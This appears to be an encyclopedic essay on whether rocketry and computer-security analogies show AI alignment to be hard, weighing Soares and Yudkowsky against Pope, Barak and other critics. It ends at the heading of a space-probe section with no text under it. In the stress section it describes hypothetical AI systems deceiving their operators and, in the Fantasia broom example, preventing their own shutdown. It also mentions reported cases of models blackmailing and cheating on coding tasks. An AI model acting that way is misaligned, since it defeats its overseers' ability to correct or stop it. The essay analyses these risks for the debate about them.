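# Is AI safety like rocket engineering or computer security? The case that machine learning differs, and the replies

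## What is being compared, and what an argument from analogy must show

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, including in situations its training did not cover. The systems that worry people most would outdo humans at nearly everything and do not exist yet, so people have to reason from something else to judge how hard aligning them will be. Since the mid-2010s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, have often reasoned from older kinds of engineering. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) likened the problem to building rockets, flying space probes and securing computers. Quintin Pope (2023) gave the fullest reply in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, arguing that neural networks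 behave so unlike any of these that the comparisons mislead. Judging between the two views requires knowing roughly what a neural network is and how it is made.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, with one group of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of a word). These pass through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies and adds them in a set pattern, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. The layers do this arithmetic using another set of numbers, called weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, and the same layers with different weights would produce quite different text.

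Training starts from random weights, which produce gibberish. The developers run the network over an enormous body of writing. At each position the network outputs its probabilities, and the training code looks up which token really came next. The loss measures how far off the network was: it is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the right token. Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

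new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

where η is a small step size that the developers choose. A positive slope means that raising the weight would raise the loss, so the weight goes down a little. The training code repeats this on fresh text a great many times, and the gibberish gradually turns into prose.

A language model's loss is a poor guide to what the model can do. Boaz Barak's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) compares two sizes of GPT-3. The model with 13 billion weights had a loss of 1.97, and the one with 175 billion had a loss of 1.73, which amounts to giving the right next token a probability of about 14% and 17.7% respectively. Although prediction improved only mildly, accuracy on three-digit subtraction rose from 9.2% to 94.2%. The larger model learned this ability in training, without anyone at OpenAI writing a subtraction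 routine for it.

After this first stage, a network continues any text in the style of that text, which makes it an erratic assistant. The developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as good answers to questions. Next, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers train a second network to predict those picks, then adjust the first network's weights so that its answers get high scores from the second. This step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The scoring network is also a product of training, and Pope grants that the creators of such learned scores often do not know exactly what the scores reward. For newer models, developers also use tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests.

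Training a machine learning model differs from assembling designed parts. A rocket engineer picks a valve for a purpose and writes down the pressure it has to withstand. A programmer writes the line that checks a password, and when the check fails, somebody can find that line. AI developers also write code, but it specifies only how the layers connect, how to compute the loss and how the weights should change. The finished model's behavior depends on the weights, which nobody wrote and which people can read only with difficulty.

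In his talk, Soares told the audience that "the AI system is its source code". He was answering the fear that a machine might break free of its programming, and he was right that it can't, since a computer only executes instructions. But the statement explains less well where a trained model's behaviour comes from, because a polite chatbot and a vicious one can run on identical code and differ only in their weights. Soares did consider learning in the same talk, where he called it hopeless to specify by hand what a cat looks like and warned about applying gradient descent to a black box and trusting the result. Both sides of the dispute know that developers train these systems rather than assemble them. They disagree about whether training makes alignment harder or easier than the engineering comparisons suggest.

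### What Soares and Pope claim

Soares was MIRI's executive director when he gave the talk at Google. He said that alignment looks difficult for the same reasons as rocketry, space probes and computer security: rockets are under greater stress than airplanes, which turns small faults into explosions; nobody can fetch a space probe back for repair, as they could fix a phone app; and secure code has to survive an intelligent search for loopholes. He wanted researchers to work with the caution they would give to a "security-critical rocket-launched space probe". He also said that his main reason for expecting difficulty was his own experience of working on the problems, so the comparisons were only part of his case.

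Pope wrote his reply after listening to Yudkowsky argue on the *Bankless* podcast that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope, who also works on alignment, put the chance of doom at around 5%. He thinks machine learning is its own "kind of thing". He lists results with no counterpart in rocketry or cryptography, such as the finding that swapping neighbouring layers of a network barely reduces its performance, and adds that no clever adversary is working against efforts to train good values into an AI. He compares the field to quantum mechanics, where intuitions from everyday objects mislead people. Pope takes the appeal to computer security as a prediction that researchers can use intuitions from security to judge how hard alignment is and which lines of work will succeed, which is a stronger claim than Soares makes in calling for caution.

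### The form of the argument

Take away the rockets and each comparison has the same skeleton. One reasons from a familiar field, the source, to a less familiar one, the target:

1. The source has property P.
2. In the source, P causes difficulty D.
3. The target has P.
4. So expect D in the target.

Suppose a baker's loaf comes out flat in a cold kitchen, and the baker concludes that tomorrow's cake will come out flat too. Step 2 may be false, because the yeast may have been out of date and the cold may have had nothing to do with it. Step 3 could also be false, if someone mends the heating. Even if the cold did flatten the loaf and the kitchen is just as cold tomorrow, the conclusion may not follow, because the cake rises on baking powder in a hot oven and the cold kitchen won't affect it. The cake is also sweet, unlike the loaf, but that difference doesn't affect the argument.

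The philosopher Paul Bartha turned these weak points into two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature one wants to carry over. The second, potential for generalisation, requires reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it. On this account, a critic must do more than list differences between rockets and neural networks. A difference counts against the comparison only if it affects the connection in step 2, as the baking powder does and the sugar does not. The defender must also say what P is. Soares names a different property for each comparison (stress, the impossibility of repair, intelligent search), so each needs its own test, and one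 can fail even if the other two hold.

Bartha's conditions refine an account that the philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave in the 1960s. Hesse listed the properties of the source and the target in two columns. Horizontal relations are the resemblances between the columns, and vertical relations connect the properties within each column. For example, Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Reid gives many horizontal relations, but he doesn't say how much having a moon or turning on an axis has to do with life, which is the vertical relation his conclusion depends on.

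Hesse required three things of a good analogical argument: some observable resemblance, a causal relation among the properties of the source (the case being argued from), and no known essential difference between the two cases. The old comparison of heat with a fluid failed the last condition, because a fluid is conserved and heat turned out not to be. Her conditions are a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, noted that pointed metal attracts the fluid, and proposed that it would also attract lightning. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to pointed metal. Hesse also left "essential" undefined, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sensibly corrects her by adding that what is essential varies with the argument. Boxes differ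 from rectangles in many deep ways, yet a geometer who knows that the square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter can reasonably guess that the cube has the largest volume of any box with a given surface area.

Counting resemblances cannot replace any of this. Peter Achinstein, another philosopher, observed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical structure as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody expects congruent line segments to do so. A lack of surface resemblance is therefore no objection to an analogy either. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as one system of relations that holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. It is true that a neural network is nothing like a rocket, but Soares could agree with that without conceding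 any part of his argument.

Even with good criteria, people can weigh the same analogy differently. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument for life on other planets suggestive because its conclusion was modest. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about those planets. Both principles are sound: a modest conclusion needs less support, and ignorance of the subject weakens an analogy. They conflict when someone draws a modest conclusion about something poorly understood. Much of the disagreement over AI comparisons is of this kind.

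### Explaining, suggesting and supplying evidence

People use analogies for different purposes, and some of the disagreement comes from judging an analogy meant for one purpose by the standard of another. The least demanding purpose is explanation. The first electronic computers took their name from the people, often women, whose job was to calculate, and Barak recalls that Alan Turing arrived at his abstract machine by modelling such a person at work. An analogy used for explanation needs only to give the listener the right idea.

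An analogy may also suggest something to try. Franklin ended his list with "Let the experiment be made", and for that purpose the comparison only had to make the experiment worth running. The same applies to borrowing a working method. Outside reviewers who try to break a design might be useful for an AI system even if AI systems fail for reasons that bridges and banks never do, and hiring some would test this.

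An analogy has to meet a higher standard when it is used as evidence. It can be very strong evidence when the same equations govern both things being compared, which is how engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes. Nobody has equations that cover both rockets and neural networks, so the comparisons in this dispute can't provide evidence that strong. Their strength lies somewhere between that of the pipe analogy and that of Reid's analogy between the Earth and the other planets.

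How strong an analogy must be depends on the conclusion it is meant to support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling a claim plausible can mean either that it has some degree of probability or that it has passed a first screening and deserves investigation. Darwin, writing in 1860, claimed only that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", which was enough to justify investigating what the hypothesis could explain. The claim that alignment may be hard in the way that security is hard, so work on it should start early, needs only about that much support. The claim that AI is nearly certain to kill everyone needs far more, so an analogy strong enough for the first claim may be much too weak for the second.

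### The quarrel over arguing by analogy

Some critics want much less of this kind of reasoning about AI. Barak, who teaches with metaphors and likes them, regards today's AI systems as fundamentally new objects and distrusts any article of the form "AI is like X". He considers comparisons to a stochastic parrot, a blurry JPEG of the web, a management consultancy, a genie and a new species. He usually finds that the metaphor is true of some aspect of AI but that its users take it for the whole. For example, a language model does learn to reproduce the statistics of its training text, as the parrot metaphor suggests, but someone who relied only on that metaphor would not have expected the jump in subtraction. He is equally critical of his own earlier argument that human learning is a better metaphor for deep learning than classical statistics is. The human learning metaphor suggests that networks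 should benefit greatly from a curriculum that starts with easy material, but by 2023 he had not yet seen a convincing demonstration that they do. He advises saying "this aspect of AI is like X", and so comes close to asking for the P in step 1.

An analogy meant to show what is likely also needs a reason for choosing that comparison over others. Someone who wants to convey that a charming young AI could turn dangerous may compare it to a chimpanzee raised by a family at home, but families raise golden retrievers at home too. The chimpanzee is enough to show that a well-treated creature *can* turn on its keepers. To show that an AI probably will, the speaker must explain why it is more like the chimpanzee than the dog, and that explanation would have to come from facts about how AI systems form their dispositions. Given those facts, the analogy would add little to the argument. Without them,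 people may mistake a vivid comparison for a model of how AI systems work.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this sort of criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. The three critics have a stake in the matter, since they founded the company Mechanize and, as they note at the start, their opponents expect Mechanize's work to destroy the world. They complain that the book rests on parables. Its chapter on why AIs would end up with alien motives contains about 800 words of dialogue between two extraterrestrials and over 1,400 words about an invented company but, by their account, effectively no empirical research. Since the book's thesis concerns what existing training methods produce, they think it fair to ask for evidence from existing models.

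It is fair to ask for demonstrations, but the critics also report that the book's online appendix lists six kinds of real misbehaviour by AI models, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, which they read as human vices rather than alien ones. So the two camps share some evidence but disagree about what it means. One reader objected that some risks would appear only in very capable systems, so demanding demonstrations now would rule out the argument whether or not it is sound. This objection also has force, but the argument's premises still need support from somewhere else.

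The critics of parables use them too. Barnett and colleagues argue that friendly behaviour is good evidence of friendly motives by describing a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a poisoning plot, but nobody would believe that without specific evidence. Step 2 holds here, because kindness among coworkers does tend to come from goodwill, and everybody has long experience of coworkers. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the move from coworkers to AI. They argue that an AI says friendly things because its developers trained it repeatedly until it did, and that many different motives could lie behind that behaviour. The cookie example doesn't show whether the training also instils goodwill, which is the question in dispute.

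The most useful exchange on method concerned an analogy with biological risk. David Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024) compares dangerous pathogens with dangerous AI. Pathogens attack bodies, which medicine understands better every year, while an AI could do harm through computers, institutions and infrastructure. Laboratories that handle pathogens have safety standards and reporting duties, and Manheim found next to none in AI. He judged the differences "much more compelling" than the similarities, though he allowed that similar strategies could still be useful in both fields. A commenter named Steve replied that it makes no sense to weigh similarities against differences in the abstract. He used himself and Manheim as an example. They are nearly identical for a conversation about the heart and blood vessels, but may have nothing in common for one about films.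 A difference may or may not undermine a particular inference, and there is no further question of whether two things are analogous overall.

Manheim answered that most people do not take such care, and that loose talk of AI as a pathogen was doing harm. Yet his own examples support Steve's point. He was content for someone to say that COVID-19 showed the need to intervene early against anything that grows exponentially, an inference that rests on one named shared property. He strongly opposed saying that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens, which carries over a whole body of rules without considering what each rule is for. Manheim offered to add "Often" to his title, which Steve thought an improvement, and by then they disagreed about little of substance.

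When sceptics about AI risk point out that past technologies spread slowly, or that past predictions of doom failed, believers in the risk reply that AI is different because a sufficiently intelligent system would get round whatever held the earlier cases back. Sceptics object that if the future system is vague enough, believers can give that reply to every precedent, and no observation could count against it. This is a good objection to people who say only that AI is different, but it has less force against someone who names the difference. For example, electricity never automated all mental work, but electricity does no mental work, while AI systems already do some. Electricity's record is therefore little evidence about whether AI will automate all of it.

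Optimists also use the claim that "AI is different". Pope says roughly this about comparisons with rockets and cryptosystems, and he supports it with an analogy to quantum mechanics. He writes that quantum mechanics has no real counterpart in classical physics, and that people who reason about it from bouncing balls or waves go wrong as soon as they attempt anything nontrivial. He sees the odd results of machine learning, like quantum tunnelling, as a sign of a very strange domain. This argument from analogy has the same four steps: quantum mechanics has results that fit no older framework; this makes borrowed intuitions unreliable there; machine learning has such results too; so borrowed intuitions will be unreliable about machine learning.

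History lends step 2 some support. Nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tiny tuning forks and searched the lines in the spectrum of light for the frequency patterns of a vibrating object, but quantum theory later explained the lines in an entirely different way. Step 2 is harder to justify for machine learning. Physicists have a theory from which they can work out which classical intuitions fail, and where. Nobody has a comparable theory of neural networks, so nobody can infer from strange results alone which borrowed intuitions to discard. A network might still work after its layers are swapped and yet share with secure software the one property that Soares had in mind. If strangeness is a reason to distrust comparisons, it is an equal reason to distrust comforting ones, such as Pope's own advice to look at how children acquire their values. Pope's answer is that brains and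 neural networks learn on similar principles. This is a claim about causes in both the source and the target of the analogy, so evidence can support or undermine it.

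## The rocket comparison: stress, aim and theory before launch

People compare AI safety to rocket engineering to make three different arguments. The stress argument is that powerful machines break more easily than weak ones and do more damage when they break. The aim argument is that the moon is a small target, and that a good outcome from very capable AI is also a small target. The theory argument is that nobody can steer to the moon without the mathematics of orbits, and that AI researchers lack something equally basic. The arguments have different premises, so someone can reject one and still accept another.

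### Stress

Soares aimed the stress argument at people who think "it's all just AI", and who expect the safety work on products like self-driving cars to cover machines smarter than humans as well. Someone might equally say that rockets and airplanes are all just materials and aerodynamics, yet a far larger share of rockets explode than of airplanes crash. Rockets pass through a wider range of temperatures and pressures, pass through it faster, and hold more explosives for their size. The argument goes:

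1. Rockets run under more extreme conditions than airplanes.
2. Extreme conditions turn small faults into destructive failures.
3. More capable AI will meet a wider range of conditions than today's AI, and will have more dangerous ways to fail.
4. So defects that do little harm in today's AI will do great harm in more capable AI.

Practice probably explains part of the gap in safety between rockets and airplanes. Early airplanes also crashed often, and they became safe over far more flights than any rocket has had. But stress clearly matters too, so step 2 is fairly secure and most of the doubt is about step 3.

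An AI system has no temperature, so "stress" in step 3 needs another meaning. Soares illustrates one with a system that comes to model three facts: its operators' actions affect whether it succeeds, those actions depend on what the operators believe, and it can change those beliefs. Deceiving the operators is now an option, which it never was for a program that modelled only a chessboard. A slight error in the system's objective could lead it to deceive them.

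Soares also uses the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse sets to filling a cauldron. He treats the broom as a program that looks for the action with the highest expected score, and a full cauldron scores well. Even if the broom calculates a 99.9% probability that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to raise that probability, in case there is a leak. A weak broom with this flaw spills some water, but a very capable one might stop Mickey from switching it off, since it couldn't then top up the cauldron. The same flaw does more damage as capability grows, and Soares's rocket comparison depends on this relation.

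A footnote to the talk gives a reason to worry more about flawed goals than flawed beliefs. A system that is wrong about the world tends to fail at what it is trying to do, which limits the harm. The harm from a system with accurate beliefs and a slightly wrong goal has no such limit, and the system has no reason of its own to correct the goal.

The broom is dangerous because Mickey wrote it as a maximiser. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that training doesn't normally produce maximisers. Language models predict text because training shaped them to, but he sees no sign that they *want* to predict text. When a prompt tells a model that it can influence which writing goes into its future training data, the model doesn't just pick the most predictable writing. Pope compares this to water, which runs downhill but never digs out a lakebed to get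 lower. If he is right, greater capability won't magnify a flaw in the training objective as the broom suggests. But his examples come from models trained mostly to predict text, so they are weaker evidence about systems trained to complete long tasks for a score, which are more like the broom.

Pope also expects current alignment methods to keep working as AI advances. For example, developers could apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to a network whose layout came from simulated evolution. They could also use it with a learned optimiser (a network that adjusts the weights of other networks), although they might have to retrain the optimiser first. Pope calls such problems "ordinary engineering challenges". Some evidence supports this "all just AI" position, because methods did carry over from one generation of models to the next. However, Soares describes a change after which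 a system can benefit from misleading its overseers, and a method's record before that change is weak evidence of how well it will work afterwards.

### Aim

The moon is about half a degree wide and covers roughly one part in 100,000 of the sky above the horizon. People who share MIRI's outlook sometimes ask listeners to picture a Saturn V, the rocket of the Apollo missions, with every living human on board. Asked why they assume that it won't simply land on the moon, they reply that almost all of the sky is not the moon. Set out in steps:

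1. The moon fills a tiny part of the sky, so a rocket fired without a good plan will miss it.
2. Outcomes that are good for humans are likewise a tiny part of the outcomes that a very capable AI might pursue.
3. Nobody has a good plan for steering an AI toward those outcomes.
4. So expect the first very capable AI to miss.

People often state only the second step, as if it were enough. Rogero (2025), in *Labs lack the tools to course-correct*, quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill's reply that most directions in which he could fire a gun would miss the target, but that this is little evidence about his chances if he is aiming. Rogero accepts the point and says that the chance of a hit depends on how hard the target is and how much aiming power the shooter has. He thinks alignment is like firing a musket at the moon, and that training on human data upgrades the musket to a rocket launcher.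 He presents this as a picture of his intuitions, so readers learn his position on steps 2 and 3 but get no reason to agree with it.

Critics of step 2 argue that the target is broader than it looks. On the *Bankless* podcast, Yudkowsky asked listeners to imagine all possible minds as a giant sphere, with every human in one tiny corner. Pope calls this extremely misleading. Real data with many dimensions almost never fill a sphere but bunch along thin strands with vast gaps between them, and he expects the minds that people could build soon to do the same. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by varying only 40 quantities, and another in which researchers joined parts of separately trained models. Developers also draw most of their data from human writing, so Pope expects these minds to be more like ours than the sphere suggests.

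The experiments support part of this, suggesting that networks with similar designs and similar data turn out similar to each other. Whether their aims also turn out similar to those of humans is a separate question, and 40 dimensions leave plenty of room to miss. The human data is the stronger consideration, because a model trained on most of the internet has certainly picked up human concepts, including moral ones. Soares replied in 2017 that a system can learn a great deal about what people value and use the knowledge to pursue some other objective, much as a good con artist understands honesty. The knowledge could still "leak out" into the objective, but this isn't guaranteed, and only evidence on how networks generalise from their training can settle how often it happens.

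Yudkowsky conceded in the same podcast that he wouldn't call it difficult to align an AI with our basic notions of morality. His example of a difficult task was to have an AI make a copy of a strawberry, identical down to the cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope replies that training instils a tendency roughly in proportion to the number of examples of it in the data. The data contains no examples of people duplicating strawberries, but many of people being decent or following instructions. An engineer who can aim a rocket at one patch of sky can aim it at any other, but training instils some goals more easily than others. Pope is glad of this, because a method that worked for every goal would also work for an obsession with paperclips. To get the strawberry, he would train an AI on broad aims such as following instructions and doing research, then have people supervise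 it through the project.

This weakens step 2 for today's AI. Many slightly different characters would make a good assistant, so the target is wide. For an AI with enormous power, the target is narrower, because small differences in its goals could lead to very different outcomes. How much narrower depends on whether greater capability magnifies small flaws, so the aim argument partly relies on the stress argument.

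### Theory first: *The Rocket Alignment Problem*

Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) takes place in a world where people learned to fly before anyone discovered calculus or gravitation, and where they believe the sun circles the Earth. Alfonso, a sceptic who thinks in terms of airplanes, visits Beth at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, whose initials are MIRI's. He has heard that the institute fears evil spirits will possess future "spaceplanes". Beth says the institute actually worries that if someone points a rocket at the moon and launches it, it won't get there.

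Alfonso suggests that the pilot could steer along the way. Beth suspects that steering fins will stop working high up, although a craft already on a good course might still make small corrections. Alfonso then suggests aiming at where the Moon is going to be, and Beth is fairly sure that this fails too. When she asks him to sketch the path his craft would follow, he answers, "It goes from the Earth to the Moon." When she presses him for more, he says that real winds are unpredictable and real fuel is limited. Beth complains that ideas this vague can't be refuted, because the person who holds them can always answer an objection by saying that his rocket won't do that.

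Most of the conversation is about research that seems irrelevant to Alfonso. Beth's colleagues are trying to work out how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles an airless, perfectly round Earth forever. They are also adding up ever smaller vectors. Alfonso objects that nobody will launch a spaceplane from a cannon, and that no pilot will crash because they lacked tiny vectors. Beth agrees. She works on cannonballs because anyone who could plot a moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that she can't solve it.

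An earlier MIRI essay, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015), uses the same story and explains much of the code:

| In the story | In AI research |
|---|---|
| Evil spirits that possess spaceplanes | Robots that spontaneously turn against people |
| Strong materials, and fins for heavy wind | Safety engineering, such as making software easier to inspect |
| A map of the moon | Deciding what a powerful AI should be for |
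| The path from the Earth to the moon | Alignment theory |
| The cannonball that circles the Earth | Simplified puzzles, such as how a reasoner can approve of its own way of reasoning |
| Adding up tiny vectors (calculus) | A theory of logical uncertainty |

Logical uncertainty is doubt about something a reasoner could in principle work out but hasn't, such as the millionth digit of pi. The standard theory of rational agents assumes that they have already worked out everything that follows from what they know. No real computer can do this, so in 2015 the best theories of rational agents didn't describe the best working AI systems. MIRI wanted the mathematics of logical uncertainty so that it could describe what an AI would do at all. It didn't expect an AI to run amok because it mishandled logical uncertainty, just as Beth doesn't expect a pilot to run out of vectors.

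As an argument, the dialogue comes to this:

1. A craft aimed by eye will miss the moon, however well its makers build it.
2. Its makers can't fix this by building better craft, because they lack the mathematics to describe the right path.
3. AI developers similarly lack the theory to say what a very capable system of a given design would do.
4. So better engineering won't be enough, and the theory has to come first.

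Soares has a good test for step 3, which is whether you could write the program if you had a computer of unlimited size. With such a computer, you could write a program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation and working back from the wins. After Claude Shannon worked out how to program chess in the middle of the last century, the only remaining obstacle was a shortage of computing power. Soares says that even with the unlimited computer he couldn't write a program that puts a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects, or one that fills the universe with as much diamond as possible. He takes this to mean that people are confused about alignment in the way they were confused about chess before Shannon. The 2015 essay also uses the diamond problem as its first benchmark, treating it as the equivalent of hitting the moon when fuel and wind are no concern.

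Beth gives a plan roughly no chance if it only seems like it might work. If it seems certain to work, she gives it at most 85%, and only in the best conditions. This rule makes sense for reaching the moon, which nobody does by luck, but it would have been a bad rule for neural networks, because many of them worked before anyone could explain why.

Readers complained that the dialogue takes its main point for granted. They already know that calculus exists and that a moon landing requires something like it, so Beth wins each exchange by hindsight. Readers can justify her hunches about steering fins even though she can't. One reviewer, who thought the analogy elegant on the whole, said that it unintentionally favoured MIRI. The 2015 essay is more open about the difficulty, acknowledging that early researchers who didn't yet know what "gravitation" was might have studied the aether or Aristotle's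 physics instead, and might not have been able to tell which subject was fruitless. A fairer dialogue would leave open whether Beth's subject is useful, like calculus, or fruitless, like the aether.

A defender of the dialogue conceded most of this in the discussion that followed. The defender wrote that Yudkowsky meant the story to clarify his view by describing one way the world could be, not to argue that AI research is in Beth's position. Readers would then have to look for evidence about which world they live in. This is reasonable, and the dialogue did work as an explanation for some people, including one reader who finally understood why MIRI studied such abstract puzzles. Another reader, who was new to MIRI's research at the time, came away less convinced of its value and couldn't see why the analogy should count as strong evidence that MIRI was right. But if the dialogue only explains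 step 3, nobody should cite it as support for that step.

Several objections concern whether the theory is needed. One commenter thought that after a few launches had missed, mathematicians could fit a curve relating the moon's position to the direction of thrust, with no theory of gravity. The defender thought basic research doesn't realistically work that way. The commenter has a point, because engineers do get a long way with rough rules found by trial, but only where they can tolerate failed launches. The dialogue doesn't mention that a launch might be irreversible, so Beth has no good answer to someone who would rather try and see.

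Another reader compared MIRI to tenth-century Chinese philosophers trying to make the Saturn V safe using what they know about fire arrows. A reply in the same thread said that MIRI was more like Chinese mathematicians working on calculus and gravity, which is hard but far easier than designing safety systems for a rocket nobody has seen. The history of rocketry partly supports both comparisons. Newton's mechanics was indispensable for reaching the moon and was ready centuries in advance, but it was not nearly enough. Chemists had to find fuels by dangerous trial and error, including an oxidiser that tended to explode and take off fingers, and engineers had to invent heat shielding for temperatures of about 1,650 °C. Newton also had observations of planets and falling bodies to work from. Without any data on moving objects, he could have written down endless consistent laws of motion but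 could not have told which were true.

Theory has also misled people about neural networks. Pope recalls that classical learning theory gave researchers reason to expect very large networks to memorise their training data and fail on anything new. The networks generalised well, and theorists revised their assumptions afterwards. This counts against trusting a theory that nobody has tested on real networks, but it doesn't refute the theory argument, because a correct theory could still be necessary.

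The reviewer's best objection is that orbital mechanics and a working rocket are more or less all engineers need to reach the moon, whereas a perfect account of how ideal agents make decisions would not show what goals a particular network has or how to change them. That would take a theory of training, and the puzzles in the table are not about training.

Developers made language models more capable without any of Beth's mathematics, but this is weak evidence against the theory argument, because the 2015 essay allows for such progress. In it, an imagined civilisation reaches space after years of trial and error, and only then discovers that getting off the planet isn't the same as getting somewhere in particular. Developers have also made some progress in getting AI to behave as intended without the theory, which is stronger evidence against the argument.

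### "Grown, not crafted"

Critics of the rocket comparison often say that neural networks are not like rockets. Many people on MIRI's side now agree, and think the difference makes matters worse. Rocket engineers work from known physics, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs are "grown, not crafted", meaning that developers understand the training process but not the weights it produces. On *Bankless*, Yudkowsky spoke of "giant inscrutable matrices" and wondered whether people needed a different method altogether. The book's central thesis, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, therefore covers any superintelligence built on something like current techniques and "the present understanding of AI".

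Rogero uses the point against labs that plan to observe their AIs and correct course as they go. Extra thrusters, a radio and test flights in the atmosphere are useful for a rocket, but they don't help much if nobody knows the physics of space, and he thinks that AI's counterpart to orbital mechanics "has yet to be invented". He calls this his main crux. He acknowledges that work on auditing AI systems might offer some chance of correcting course, and says this probably deserves a closer look. If such audits can reliably find a hidden goal in a model, then developers can correct course without a complete theory, and his conclusion is much weaker.

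The reply is a fair caution to anyone who took comfort from the Apollo landings, because the Apollo engineers knew a great deal about rockets. But if AI differs from rocketry in so basic a respect, the failure rate of rockets is no longer a guide to that of AI, and the case for pessimism has to rest on the lack of understanding itself. That case needs a further premise, that people can't reliably get what they want from something they don't understand.

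That premise has exceptions. For example, people bred gentle dogs for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. One reply is that breeders started with an animal whose character they already knew and changed it gradually, whereas AI developers start from random numbers. But developers also have an advantage, because gradient descent adjusts behaviour directly, while breeders could only choose among the puppies they got. Calling AI "grown" therefore describes something real about it, but doesn't settle how badly training is likely to go.

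### Being wrong in one's own favour

Near the end of the *Bankless* interview, Yudkowsky said that he was certainly wrong about something, but that he would have to be wrong in a way that made the problem easier. He said that someone building a first rocket is bound to make mistakes, but that it would be surprising if a mistake made the rocket "go twice as high, on half the fuel you thought was required".

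A small calculation shows how surprising. Suppose an engineer designs a rocket that weighs 10 tonnes on the pad, of which 5 are fuel. Ignore the air and treat the burn as very short. The speed at the end of the burn is then

v = u × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel)

where u is the speed of the exhaust. The design gives v = u × ln 2, or about 0.69u. With half the fuel the rocket weighs 7.5 tonnes, and v is u × ln 1.5, or about 0.41u. Height grows with the square of speed, so going twice as high takes 1.41 times the planned speed, which is 0.98u. The half-empty rocket could manage this only if its exhaust were about 2.4 times as fast as the engineer believed. Engineers don't overlook that sort of thing, and there are many more ways for a rocket to do worse than its design. They also chose the design because their calculations favoured it, so the errors they haven't found are more likely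 to be flattering ones.

Pope agrees with the remark, apart from his dislike of rocket analogies, if Yudkowsky meant that *optimists* who find an error should expect more trouble. On the other reading, which Pope thinks the recording supports, Yudkowsky meant that his own errors would probably not make alignment any easier. Pope calls this an extremely serious mistake, because in the analogy Yudkowsky is the onlooker who says the rocket won't fly, rather than the engineer who says it will. If that onlooker turns out to be wrong about rockets, the rocket is more likely to fly.

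For example, a critic might start out thinking that a project is as likely to fail as to succeed. She might then find three independent arguments for failure, each of which triples the odds. The odds of failure would now be 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, which gives the project a 3.6% chance of success. If one of the arguments turned out to be worthless, the odds would fall to 9 to 1 and the chance of success would rise to 10%, so she would still expect failure but be less sure of it. For an engineer with three such arguments for success, the same discovery would lower the chance of success from 96.4% to 90%.

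Pope could think of one case in which an error should make a pessimist more pessimistic. If Yudkowsky had put the chance of survival at one in 1,000,000 before looking at any evidence, and encouraging evidence had then raised his estimate to one in 10,000, an error in that evidence would lower it again. But Pope doubts that Yudkowsky reasons this way, because he usually presents his evidence as grounds for alarm.

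A pessimist could reply that he already knew he was wrong about something and allowed for it in his estimate. That would be a good reason to keep his estimate when someone merely tells him he is fallible, but it is no reason to expect that finding the errors will make things look worse.

In the comments on Pope's post, one reader agreed that the analogy was bad and described how pessimists go wrong. They list a project's problems in advance and then try to think of solutions, so they can easily foresee that the heat of re-entry will destroy the ship but fail to imagine that someone will invent better heat-resistant tiles. A second reader thought Yudkowsky had meant only that engineers rarely solve a problem by accident, without noticing. Edison, for example, didn't stumble on the tungsten filament while thinking about something else, and light bulbs took decades to get one. The first reader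 replied that Yudkowsky had been discussing whether people would solve the alignment problem at all, and that the narrower point had little to do with that.

The second commenter then reconstructed the reasoning, which is that things are usually harder than people think, as they would be if Yudkowsky is right, and rarely easier, as they would be if he is wrong. The commenter noticed that this argument is weak because it depends on who "people" are. Builders tend to underestimate difficulty, but outside observers often overestimate it, and Yudkowsky counts himself among the builders without saying why.

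Pope gives an example of Yudkowsky overestimating how hard it was to get a machine learning method to work. In an exchange with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for teaching AI to produce images, couldn't have worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, has said that they did, with less than a day's work. This is a single case, and it concerns getting an AI to do something rather than getting it to want the right thing. The second commenter had asked which of these kinds of expertise was relevant, and nobody in the thread settled the question. A third participant claimed that alignment already had an equivalent of the heat-resistant tile: training that uses human preferences from the beginning instead of adding them at the end. The first commenter disagreed but declined to argue the point there.

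## The space-probe comparison: systems that must work the first time

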